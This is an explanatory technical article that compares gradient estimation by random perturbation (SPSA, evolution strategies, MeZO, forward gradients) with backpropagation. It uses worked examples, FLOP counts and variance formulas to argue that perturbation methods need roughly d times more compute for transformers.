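# Why estimating gradients by random perturbation costs transformers far more compute than backpropagation

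## What does it mean to estimate a gradient by random perturbation?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the search for weights that make it useful. Engineers train nearly all networks, including the transformers behind current language models, by gradient descent with backpropagation, which calculates exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error. Zeroth-order methods instead estimate this by adding random noise to the weights, running the network again, recording how the error changed, and combining the results of such trials. They appeal mostly because running a network takes less memory than differentiating it and because they work even where no derivative exists, but they require many trials when the network is large.

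### Loss, gradient and transformer

The loss L(w) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on some data when its weights are w, a list of d numbers. The partial derivative of L for one weight is the slope of the loss as that weight alone changes. All d partial derivatives together form the gradient, ∇L, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent therefore moves the other way:

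w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The training program repeats this step many times, using a fresh batch of examples each time. Popular optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient before applying it, but they still take a gradient as input. A zeroth-order method usually keeps the update rule but replaces ∇L with an estimate, ĝ.

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication: the network multiplies every token's vector by the same weight matrices, with a simple nonlinear function in between. Attention moves information between tokens by adding to each token's vector a weighted mixture of information from the tokens before it, in proportions computed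 from the vectors themselves. A last matrix turns the final vectors into probabilities for the next token. A run from input to loss is called a forward pass, and its intermediate values are called activations. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) notes that matrices hold most of the trainable weights in such architectures.

For a language model in pretraining, the long first phase of learning from raw text, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, write the loss as

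L(w) = average over texts of − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token xᵢ that actually came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one quarter adds log 4, or about 1.39. However long the text and however many weights the model has (about 350 million in one of their test models), the forward pass ends in one number.

### How backpropagation obtains every derivative

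An example network has two layers with one weight each. The lower layer computes h = w₁x, the upper layer computes y = w₂h, and the loss is L = ½(y − t)², where x is the input and t is the target. With x = 2, t = 1, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5, the forward pass gives h = 6, y = 3 and L = 2.

The backward pass starts from the loss. A tiny increase in y raises L by y − t = 2 times as much, so the error signal at the output is 2. Since w₂ is multiplied by h to give y, its partial derivative is 2 × 6 = 12. Multiplying the error signal by w₂ gives the slope of the loss with respect to h, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Since w₁ is multiplied by x to give h, its partial derivative is 1 × 2 = 2. The gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is therefore (2, 12).

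Backpropagation sends one signal backward through the network. At each layer, the chain rule converts it into the signal for the layer below, and multiplying the signal by an activation gives the derivative for each weight. In a transformer, the signal is a vector for each token and the weights are in matrices. The derivative for a matrix entry is still the signal at that entry's output times the activation at its input, summed over tokens. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation*, call these signals sensitivities. Backpropagation uses more memory than a forward pass alone because the activations have to remain available for these multiplications until the signal comes back.

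Backpropagation does not need more passes when a model has more weights. Baur and Strassen proved that computing a function and all d of its partial derivatives takes about five times as long as computing the function alone, whatever d is, under some restrictions on the elementary operations. University of Washington lecture notes on automatic differentiation restate the theorem.

### The estimators

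Someone who can only run the network forward could still find the gradient by changing one weight at a time. Write eᵢ for the list with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere, and ε for a small step. The finite-difference estimate of the i-th partial derivative is

ĝᵢ = [L(w + εeᵢ) − L(w − εeᵢ)] / (2ε)

This is accurate but too slow to be practical. It takes 2d forward passes, so a single update of a model with 350 million weights would take 700 million passes.

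The two-point estimator, also known as SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), changes all the weights at once. Draw a random vector z whose d entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and compute

ĝ = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / (2ε) · z

Only two measurements go into this whatever the dimension, the property that Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, puts at the centre of the method. The fraction is one number, the slope of the loss along z. Multiplying it by z spreads that number over all the weights. (Spall's own formula divides by each entry of z instead. With entries of plus or minus one, the choice that Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, use in their formula, the two versions coincide. Gaussian entries can fall arbitrarily close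 to zero, so Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, multiply.)

One z gives a crude estimate, and the obvious remedy is to average over n independent ones at a price of 2n forward passes:

ĝ = (1/n) Σᵢ [L(w + εzᵢ) − L(w − εzᵢ)] / (2ε) · zᵢ

Evolution strategies (ES) arrive at nearly the same place from a different tradition, in which a population of n mutated networks competes on a score. The basic ES estimator in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, becomes, in the notation used here,

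ĝ = (1/(nε)) Σᵢ L(w + εzᵢ) · zᵢ

Evolution strategies (ES) maximise a reward, so they add the estimated gradient to the weights, whereas minimising a loss would mean subtracting it. In practice, they evaluate each perturbation zᵢ and its mirror image −zᵢ. Averaging over these pairs makes the ES formula identical to the averaged two-point estimator, apart from later adjustments such as replacing raw scores with ranks.

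The forward gradient replaces the measured slope with an exact one:

ĝ = (∇L · z) z

The product ∇L · z is the directional derivative. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) computes it by forward-mode automatic differentiation, which carries the effect of a perturbation through the network alongside the forward pass and never needs the whole gradient. In the two-layer network above, with z = (1, 1), h changes at a rate of 2, y at a rate of 0.5 × 2 + 6 = 7, and the loss at a rate of 2 × 7 = 14. This is the sum of the two partial derivatives, 2 and 12, which cannot be recovered from the sum alone.

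The forward gradient is not strictly a zeroth-order method, because it computes a derivative. But it is the limit of the two-point estimator as ε shrinks to zero, which makes it useful for judging zeroth-order methods. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) suggests that it could serve as a theoretical upper bound on how well zeroth-order training performs. The bound may not always hold, since Malladi and colleagues think a nonzero ε might improve how a model generalises. The forward gradient measures the slope along z more precisely than the two-point estimator does, but it doesn't reduce the randomness of z itself.

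### Why the estimate is right on average

For small ε the measured slope is close to zᵀ∇L, and the rest is one line:

E[ĝ] ≈ E[z zᵀ∇L] = E[z zᵀ] ∇L = ∇L

The last step holds because the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one, which makes E[z zᵀ] the identity matrix. Written out for a single weight, as Baydin and colleagues do in their proof, the estimate is

ĝᵢ = (∂L/∂wᵢ) zᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∂L/∂wⱼ) zᵢzⱼ

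The average of zᵢ² is one, so the left-hand term averages to the true derivative. Each zᵢzⱼ averages to zero, so the sum does too over many draws. In any single draw, the sum's d − 1 terms do not cancel, so the slopes of all the other weights add noise to the estimate for weight i.

With a larger ε, the average estimate is the exact gradient of a slightly different function, the loss averaged over nearby weights. Salimans and colleagues consider this smoothing an advantage when the original objective has jumps.

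### A worked example with three weights

Let L(w) = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² and w = (2, −1, 0.5). The loss is 5.25 and the true gradient is 2w = (4, −2, 1). We use ε = 0.1 and perturbations whose entries are each +1 or −1.

Suppose we draw z = (1, 1, −1). Adding 0.1z to the weights gives (2.1, −0.9, 0.4), with loss 5.38, and subtracting it gives (1.9, −1.1, 0.6), with loss 5.18. The slope along z is (5.38 − 5.18)/0.2 = 1, so the estimate is 1 × z = (1, 1, −1). A second draw, z = (1, −1, −1), gives losses of 5.78 and 4.78, a slope of 5 and the estimate (5, −5, −5). Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, (4, −2, 1). Their average, (3, −2, −3), is closer, though it has the wrong sign for w₃.

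There are only four distinct estimates in this example, because z and −z always produce the same one:

| Perturbation z | L(w + εz) | L(w − εz) | Slope along z | Estimate ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1) | 5.38 | 5.18 | 1 | (1, 1, −1) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 5.78 | 4.78 | 5 | (5, −5, −5) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 5.58 | 4.98 | 3 | (3, 3, 3) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 5.98 | 4.58 | 7 | (7, −7, 7) |
| Average of all four | | | | (4, −2, 1) |

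The average over the full set is the true gradient, as proved. Computing it took eight loss measurements, whereas finite differences would have taken six. Independent random draws would also cover the set unevenly.

Poor estimates can still train the network. A descent step with η = 0.1 along the two-draw average (3, −2, −3) lowers the loss from 5.25 to 4.17, compared with 3.36 for the same step along the true gradient. Some progress is nearly guaranteed for small enough steps, because the dot product of a single estimate with the true gradient is the square of the slope along z, which cannot be negative. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2024) describes the forward gradient as the shadow of the true gradient on the line through the random direction. More exactly, the estimate is that shadow multiplied by the squared length of z, which is 3 here and would be d for d entries of plus or minus one.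 So as d grows, the estimate tends to point in a worse direction and to be longer, which forces smaller steps.

The example also shows why Salimans and colleagues use mirrored pairs. The one-sided ES formula multiplies z = (1, 1, −1) by 5.38/0.1 = 53.8, although the slope along z is only 1. Nearly all of the 53.8 comes from the loss at the starting point. That contribution averages out over many draws, but subtracting the loss at the mirrored point removes it within a single pair.

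### One number against d numbers

Each two-point measurement gives one linear equation for the gradient. The two draws above give g₁ + g₂ − g₃ = 1 and g₁ − g₂ − g₃ = 5, so g₂ = −2 and g₁ − g₃ = 3. The true gradient (4, −2, 1) satisfies both equations, but so does (103, −2, 100). A measurement along a third independent direction would determine the gradient. With d weights, recovering the whole gradient takes d independent directions unless something else is known about its structure.

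Backpropagation computes all d components of the gradient in one forward and one backward pass. Training may not need all of them to be accurate, since a roughly downhill direction can be enough. *An Educated Guess* (2026) describes a perturbation as a guess at the gradient, usually a bad one in high dimensions. The comparison with backpropagation therefore depends on how many perturbations it takes to get an acceptable estimate.

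### From engineering to language models

The two-point estimator dates from Spall (1992), in *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation*. Spall had in mind systems whose derivatives nobody could write down; the 1998 overview discusses traffic signals and the search for buried objects. Spall reports that, under fairly general conditions, simultaneous perturbation reaches the same accuracy as finite differences in the same number of iterations with 1/d as many loss measurements, where d is the number of parameters. This large saving is over finite differences, not backpropagation, and Spall generally advises using a direct gradient where one is conveniently and reliably available.

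Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES to train neural networks that play games and control simulated robots, spreading the work over as many as 1,440 processors. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues introduced MeZO, which applies the two-point estimator to fine-tuning, the further training of an already pretrained model. They used it on language models of up to 66 billion weights, and by default it uses one perturbation per step. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of billion-parameter language models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives their population size as 30, where earlier practice had assumed thousands. Sarkar and colleagues used populations of up to 1,048,576 to pretrain a recurrent language model, which reads text one step at a time. For fine-tuning, *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (Chaubard,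 Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) used compute for fewer steps with many perturbations each, instead of MeZO's long runs. In November 2026, Ma and colleagues tried a MeZO-style estimator on pretraining a 355-million-weight transformer. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while backpropagation with a standard optimizer went below 3.0 in the same number of steps. They kept random perturbation only for estimating the curvature of the loss.

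## What does one backward pass cost, and what does one perturbation cost?

Nearly all of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so we can estimate its compute by counting the FLOPs (floating-point additions and multiplications) in one matrix layer. For each token, a layer that computes y = Wx multiplies each weight by one entry of x and adds the product to one entry of y. That takes 2 FLOPs per weight, so a forward pass through a model with d weights takes about 2d FLOPs per token.

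### The two halves of a backward pass

The backward pass starts each layer with an error signal δ, the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of y. From it the program computes

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

∂L/∂x = Wᵀδ

The product δxᵀ gives the derivative for every weight. It takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 2 FLOPs. The product Wᵀδ gives the signal for the layer below, and it also takes 2 FLOPs per weight because it uses each weight once. The backward pass therefore takes about 4d FLOPs per token, and an exact gradient takes about 6d including the forward pass.

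*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on scaling Earth-observation models, derives the count this way. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, turns it into the usual rule of thumb that training takes 6 FLOPs per weight per token. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their blocks, d counts only the weights that a token uses.

The research group Epoch AI puts the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute between 1:1 and 3:1. Deep networks with large batches, the normal case today, have a ratio near 2:1. The ratio is close to 1:1 when the bottom layer accounts for most of the network's compute, because that layer has no layer below it that needs a signal. With very small batches, the arithmetic of updating the weights becomes a noticeable share of the compute and raises the ratio. Fine-tuning can lower it if most weights stay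 frozen and only small added matrices learn. The frozen layers still have to pass the signal down but need no weight derivatives, so an exact gradient takes about 4d FLOPs per token.

### When attention matters

Attention also multiplies activations by other activations to compare each token with the ones before it. These multiplications involve no weights, and their number grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, counts 6 × (text length) × (model width) × (number of layers) FLOPs per token for them in training, including both the forward and backward passes.

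For a typical architecture, *How To Scale Your Model* gives the ratio of attention FLOPs to weight-matrix FLOPs as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model width. At a width of about 8,000, the two are equal when the text is about 64,000 tokens long. This formula includes comparisons with later tokens, but a language model can skip those, which halves the ratio. Attention matters at shorter lengths in smaller models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) finds that it takes 18.8% of the FLOPs in a model with half a billion weights at a length of 4,096 tokens.

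Longer texts increase the compute needed for an exact gradient and for a perturbation in about the same proportion, so text length hardly affects the comparison between them. Attention multiplies pairs of activation matrices. Each product has two derivatives, one for each matrix, so its backward pass takes about twice as much compute as its forward pass, just as it does for a weight matrix. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) applies this factor of two to both attention and the weight matrices.

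### What one perturbation costs

The two-point estimator runs two forward passes and no backward pass. This takes 4d FLOPs per token, two thirds of the 6d that backpropagation takes to compute an exact gradient.

A one-sided difference takes even less compute. It compares every perturbed loss with the same unperturbed loss, so each extra perturbation takes only 2d. But the curvature of the loss introduces an error. For the first draw in the three-weight example above, the one-sided slope would be (5.38 − 5.25)/0.1 = 1.3, while the true slope is 1.

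The forward gradient computes the slope along z exactly, but it needs more arithmetic. Let V be the part of the perturbation that belongs to the matrix W, and let ẋ be the rate at which the layer's input changes as the weights move along z. The output then changes at the rate

ẏ = Vx + Wẋ

*Memory Savings at What Cost?* (Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for a general layer. Each of the two products takes 2 FLOPs per weight, and computing Wx in the forward pass takes another 2. The total is 6d per token, the same as for backpropagation, but it yields only one slope. Further perturbations on the same batch can share Wx, so each of these takes 4d. Baydin and colleagues nevertheless give a higher running time for reverse mode, because it has to record the forward pass and then reverse the flow of data.

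### Generating noise and rewriting weights

A two-point step also has to change the weights. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), a study of fine-tuning single layers, breaks a MeZO step into three perturbations, two forward passes and one update. The program adds εz to the weights, subtracts 2εz, adds εz again to return to the starting point, and then takes the actual training step. The cost of these four rewrites depends on how many weights change and not on how many tokens the model reads. Timings for a seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model on one GPU show this clearly:

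| Fine-tuning task | Two forward passes | Noise and weight changes | Share of step spent on noise and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 0.18 s | 0.69 s | 80% |
| SST-2 | 0.44 s | 0.69 s | 61% |
| WSC | 1.07 s | 0.69 s | 39% |
| CB | 2.92 s | 0.69 s | 19% |
| DROP | 5.84 s | 0.69 s | 11% |

The share varies widely in other studies too. *Universally Empowering Zeroth-Order Optimization via Adaptive Layer-wise Sampling* (2026) attributes about 46% of a MeZO step on a model with 6.7 billion weights to noise and updates. In *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025), everything except the two forward passes takes 5% to 23% of the running time.

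Perturbing fewer weights removes most of this overhead. When *Dominant-Layer ZO* restricts training to one layer, the 0.69 seconds shrink to about 0.02. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) perturbs only small adapter matrices of rank 2, and its overhead beyond plain inference ranges from about 10% on a 1.2-billion-weight model to 2% on a 32-billion-weight one. The whole model still has to run to produce a loss, so the forward passes take as much compute as before, and such methods can at best approach 4d.

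These are shares of time. The overhead is a much smaller share of FLOPs, because generating noise and rewriting a weight takes perhaps a few dozen operations per step, while the forward passes use 4 FLOPs per weight for every token in the batch.

### Why an exact gradient is cheap for any number of weights

Backpropagation takes three times the FLOPs of a forward pass whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. For almost any function that a program computes step by step, computing the gradient takes a small constant multiple of the work of computing the function. Researchers call this the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the observation to Phil Wolfe in 1982 and to later work by Andreas Griewank.

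Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, give a short proof. Suppose a program computes the loss in T elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with only a few inputs. Draw an arrow from every value to each result that uses it directly. Write v̄ⱼ for the slope of the loss with respect to the value vⱼ. The chain rule gives

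v̄ⱼ = Σᵢ v̄ᵢ · ∂vᵢ/∂vⱼ

where the sum covers the results vᵢ at the ends of the arrows leaving vⱼ. The program starts from the loss, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and works backward, so it already has every v̄ᵢ on the right when it reaches vⱼ.

Each arrow requires one multiplication, one addition and a local derivative. The local derivative takes little computation because the values it needs are already available. For example, the derivative of uv with respect to u is v, and the derivative of exp(u) is exp(u). Every operation has only a few inputs, so the number of arrows is at most a constant times T. The whole gradient therefore takes at most C × T operations, where C depends on the kinds of elementary operation and not on d.

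Multiplying 1,000 numbers together takes 999 multiplications. The partial derivative with respect to each number is the product of the other 999, so computing all the derivatives separately would take nearly a million multiplications. The backward sweep reuses the partial products from the forward pass and takes about 3,000 multiplications in total.

The constant depends on what one counts. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the Baur–Strassen bound for polynomials, under which the smallest circuit for the gradient is at most five times as large as the smallest circuit for the polynomial. Gasnikov and colleagues also quote a factor of three from Baur and Strassen, but it covers only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is a constant. For practical programs, *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a bound of six and a typical value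 between two and three. The transformer's 6d/2d = 3 is at the top of that range.

Forward mode has no such guarantee for a training loss. A value near the top of the network depends on nearly all the weights below it, so to produce the full gradient, forward mode has to carry a separate slope for each of those weights through every later operation. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) compares the two methods for a program with p inputs. For each arrow in the computation graph, backpropagation needs one multiplication and one addition, while forward mode needs p multiplications and almost as many additions.

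The computation needed to find every derivative of a function depends on how many inputs and outputs it has. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* states that, for a function with p inputs and q outputs, forward mode takes a constant times p runs of the function and reverse mode takes a constant times q. A training loss has d inputs and one output, which is the best case for reverse mode and the worst for forward mode. Forward mode would need less computation for a function with one input and many outputs. The forward gradient avoids the factor of d only because it fixes one direction z in advance and computes only the slope along z.

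Even in reverse mode, computing the full matrix of second derivatives takes on the order of d times as much work as evaluating the function, according to the standard bounds that Gasnikov and colleagues cite.

### What backpropagation costs in memory

A plain forward pass can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but backpropagation must store or recompute them to calculate the weight derivatives.

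Storing all the activations for the backward pass takes a lot of memory when the model and batch are large. How To Scale Your Model describes a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, on a batch of four million tokens. If each layer stores roughly 20 vectors per token, at two bytes per number, the activations take up 84 terabytes, spread over many processors.

Activation checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only some activations, called checkpoints. When the backward pass reaches a stretch of layers without stored activations, the program runs that stretch forward again from the nearest checkpoint, computes the derivatives and discards the activations. If every layer runs forward twice in total, the extra compute is one forward pass, and an exact gradient takes about 8d FLOPs per token. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) gives the same increase, a factor of 1.33. A perturbation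 pair therefore takes half as much compute as an exact gradient with checkpointing, compared with two thirds without it.

The memory then grows with the square root of the number of layers. Suppose a network has p layers, each with the same amount of activation memory, and the program places a checkpoint every k layers. It stores p/k checkpoints and, during the backward pass, the activations of one stretch of k layers. The total, p/k + k, is smallest when k = √p, which gives 2√p. For 64 layers, that means eight stretches of eight layers, and memory for 16 layers instead of the 64 that ordinary backpropagation needs. Panchal and colleagues list this square-root rule alongside compute that grows with log p. The logarithm comes from schedules by Griewank and Walther that can recompute a layer several times. With the single level of checkpoints described here, the extra compute is one forward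 pass at any depth.

In a transformer, a checkpoint can be just a layer's input, which is much smaller than everything the layer computes. In the 84-terabyte example, storing only these inputs would take about 4.2 terabytes, plus working memory for the layer being recomputed.

Engineers can also avoid most of the recomputation with selective checkpointing, which stores the outputs of the matrix multiplications, since these take a lot of compute to redo, and recomputes only the lighter operations between them. By Ahmed and Oyallon's count for Llama-style models, this stores about 12 vectors of the model's width per token and layer, compared with 2 for full checkpointing, and keeps the compute near 6d. Their method recomputes only the largest two thirds of the components in each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes every token separately. The gradient is no longer exact, but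 the compute for those blocks returns to that of ordinary backpropagation. In a 488-million-weight model, the method raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 1.7%.

A perturbation method that runs its trials one after another needs activation memory for only about one layer at a time. Panchal and colleagues note that running n trials in parallel multiplies this memory by n. How much memory the method saves in real fine-tuning also depends on the memory used by the weights and the optimizer.

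### One billion weights and one million tokens

Consider a model with d = 10⁹ weights and a batch of 10⁶ tokens. Ahmed and Oyallon trained on batches of almost exactly this size, with models of up to 953 million weights. A forward pass takes 2 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, not counting attention. The times below are for a processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, which is realistic for a single data-centre GPU.

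| Method | FLOPs per update | Relative to backpropagation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 15 seconds |
| Backpropagation with full checkpointing | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.33 | 20 seconds |
| One perturbation pair | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 0.67 | 10 seconds |
| One forward gradient | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 | 15 seconds |
| 1,000 perturbation pairs | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 667 | 2.8 hours |
| Differences for one weight at a time | 4 × 10²⁴ | 667 million | 317 years |

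The last row uses two forward passes for each of the billion weights. One-sided differences would halve the time to about 160 years. Even if generating the noise took 100 operations per weight, it would add only 10¹¹ FLOPs to the 4 × 10¹⁵ for a pair of forward passes at this batch size, or one part in 40,000.

With a fixed amount of compute, the gap limits the number of updates in a training run. Ahmed and Oyallon trained their 488-million-weight model on 9.76 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. At the same ratio, the billion-weight model would take 20,000 updates, which require 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with backpropagation. The same compute would allow 30,000 updates with one perturbation pair each, or 30 updates with 1,000 pairs each.

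A program could also divide the batch among the 1,000 pairs, so that each pair runs on only 1,000 tokens. All the forward passes together would then take 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the same as one pair on the full batch. But each slope would come from a thousandth of the data, and the estimate would still contain only 1,000 slopes for a billion weights.

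## How many perturbations does it take to match one exact gradient?

The random error in an averaged gradient estimate determines how well the estimate points downhill. We can use this relationship to calculate how many perturbations it takes to match one backward pass.

### The error of an averaged estimate

Let g be the true gradient, and suppose ε is small enough that the measured slope along z equals z·g. The estimate from one perturbation is then (z·g)z, with squared length (z·g)²‖z‖². If the entries of z are plus or minus one, ‖z‖² is always d and (z·g)² averages to ‖g‖², so the squared length averages to d‖g‖². Because the estimate averages to g, its expected squared error is the average squared length minus ‖g‖², or (d − 1)‖g‖².

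Gaussian entries give a slightly larger error because the length of z varies too. Rotating the axes does not change the distribution of a Gaussian z, so we can let g point along the first axis. The squared length of the estimate becomes

‖g‖² z₁² (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²)

The average of z₁⁴ is 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages to 1. The total is d + 2, which leaves an error of (d + 1)‖g‖². Averaging n independent estimates divides the squared error by n:

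E‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖² = (d + 1)/n for Gaussian entries

E‖ĝ − g‖² / ‖g‖² = (d − 1)/n for entries of plus or minus one

Panchal and colleagues prove the Gaussian formula, and Chaubard and colleagues prove the other one. In the earlier example with three weights, the gradient (4, −2, 1) has squared length 21, so this second formula gives an average squared error of 2 × 21 = 42. The four possible estimates have squared errors of 22, 46, 30 and 70, which average 42.

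For a billion weights, the two formulas give practically the same result. With n = 1,000, both give a relative squared error of one million, so the noise in the estimate is 1,000 times as long as the gradient.

### How well the estimate points downhill

The cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The dot product ĝ·g averages to ‖g‖², and ‖ĝ‖² averages to (1 + (d + 1)/n)‖g‖². Dividing the first by the two lengths gives

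cosine ≈ √(n/(n + d + 1)) ≈ √(n/(n + d))

This is a ratio of averages, so it is slightly too high for very small populations. For a single perturbation, the average cosine is about 0.8/√d instead of 1/√d. With ten perturbations, the discrepancy is below 3%.

For a model with a billion weights, 1,000 perturbations give a cosine of about 0.001 between the estimate and the exact gradient, or an angle of 89.94 degrees. A million perturbations, roughly the largest population that Sarkar and colleagues used, would give 0.03. With n perturbations and d weights, a cosine of 0.5 requires n/(n + d) = 1/4, so n has to be d/3, or 333 million. A cosine of 0.9 takes 4.3 billion perturbations, more than four times the number of weights.

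### From direction to progress

A nearly perpendicular direction can still lower the loss if the step is short enough. Let λ be the largest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope changes along any direction. A standard inequality then limits how badly a step can turn out:

L(w − ηĝ) ≤ L(w) − η g·ĝ + (λη²/2)‖ĝ‖²

The term with η is the gain from moving downhill, and the term with η² is the possible loss from overshooting. Averaging over the perturbations gives

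expected decrease ≥ [η − (λη²/2)(1 + (d + 1)/n)] ‖g‖²

Noise in the estimate leaves the gain unchanged and multiplies the overshoot. With an exact gradient, the fraction (d + 1)/n disappears, the best learning rate is 1/λ, and the guaranteed decrease is ‖g‖²/(2λ). With the estimate, the best learning rate is

η = (1/λ) · n/(n + d + 1)

and the guaranteed decrease shrinks by the same factor. One update therefore achieves n/(n + d + 1) of the progress of an exact step, which is the square of the cosine. Panchal and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that the method converges, provided that the learning rate stays below twice this best value.

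Matching one exact step takes (n + d + 1)/n updates. A perturbation pair takes two thirds of the compute of an exact gradient, so an update with n pairs takes 2n/3 times as much. The product is

compute ratio ≈ (2/3)(n + d + 1)

| Perturbations per update (d = 1 billion) | Cosine with the gradient | Updates to match one exact update | Compute relative to one exact update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 667 million |
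| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 million | 667 million |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 1,001 | 667 million |
| 333 million | 0.5 | 4 | 889 million |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 2 | 1.33 billion |

Each perturbation contributes about 1/d of an exact step's progress, whether the program averages it with others or applies it alone. A larger population therefore reduces the number of steps but not the total compute. It can still save time, because many processors can evaluate the population in parallel. When n comes close to d, the total compute rises, because the independent perturbations increasingly overlap in the directions they measure.

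Activation checkpointing changes the factor of 2/3 to 1/2, and one-sided differences with a large population change it to about 1/3. Both changes are small compared with the factor of d. The billion-weight training run from the previous section takes 20,000 exact updates, or about three and a half days on one GPU. Matching those updates with random perturbations would take 667 million times the compute, or about six million years on the same GPU.

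The gap in compute also widens as models grow. If d doubles, each forward pass takes twice as much compute, and reaching the same cosine takes twice as many perturbations. Chaubard and colleagues therefore put the compute per update on the order of d² for a fixed accuracy, while backpropagation's grows in proportion to d.

Their experiments fit the prediction that population size hardly affects total compute. They trained recurrent language models with about 8.4 million weights for about 150 GPU-hours each, and the test losses were 2.00, 2.11 and 2.00 nats per byte with 64, 256 and 1,024 perturbations per update. Panchal and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned small adapters in a 13-billion-weight model to classify news articles, running the perturbations one after another. Accuracy levelled off after about 5,000 minutes with either 1 or 10 perturbations per update, and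 after 6,500 minutes with 50. The final accuracy rose a little, from 71% with 1 perturbation to 72% with 10 and 75.5% with 50.

There is also evidence that very small populations do worse even in long runs. In *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases*, Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi trained an image classifier using the exact slopes along a few random directions, redrawn at every step. With two directions, accuracy levelled off at 48.2% after 2.5 million steps. Runs with 10 and 50 directions reached higher accuracy, and ordinary gradient descent reached 68.1%. The formula predicts that using two directions slows progress without lowering the final accuracy. But it assumes that the learning rate shrinks with the population, and a rate that is too high leaves noise in the weights that extra steps cannot remove.

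### What the calculation assumes

The figure of (2/3)(n + d + 1) assumes that the loss is equally curved in all directions, so the overshoot term counts noise in each of the d directions as if the loss curved there as sharply as it does anywhere. But noise does little harm in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If most directions are flat, the effective rank, which can be far smaller than d, replaces d in the formula.

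The calculation also leaves out the noise from training on a random batch of examples. If this noise multiplies the average squared length of the exact gradient by 1 + ν, it multiplies that of the perturbation estimate by the same factor, provided all the perturbations share the batch. Both methods then lose the same share of their progress, so the ratio stays the same. The count changes if each sequence in the batch gets its own perturbation, because the same compute then yields many more slopes.

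The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's update based on its recent gradients. Noisy estimates can interact badly with this rescaling. Panchal and colleagues used the forward gradient to train a model on school mathematics problems. With plain gradient descent, the slopes along the random directions stayed between −50 and 50, while with AdamW some rose to eight to ten times their usual size. Large updates made the weights larger, which made the next slopes larger still, and some runs broke down completely. Averaging ten perturbations per update prevented the spikes, so averaging more perturbations can make training more stable even when it doesn't save compute.

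### Could a better method need fewer measurements?

The factor of d could be a weakness of this estimator or of the inequality used to judge it. Optimization theorists have studied both possibilities, mostly for convex losses, which curve upward everywhere and so have no separate valleys. A neural network's loss is not convex, but there is little reason to expect a method that is slow on convex losses to be fast in general.

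Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, proved that random perturbation usually needs at most about d times as many steps as gradient descent. The method uses one Gaussian perturbation per step and a learning rate of 1/(4(d + 4)λ). Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the result in a journal under the same title. Nesterov's accelerated version of random search, which adds momentum, also needs about d times as many steps as accelerated gradient descent, because its error after k steps falls as d²/k² rather than 1/k². For smooth nonconvex losses, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient below a given length also grows in proportion to d.

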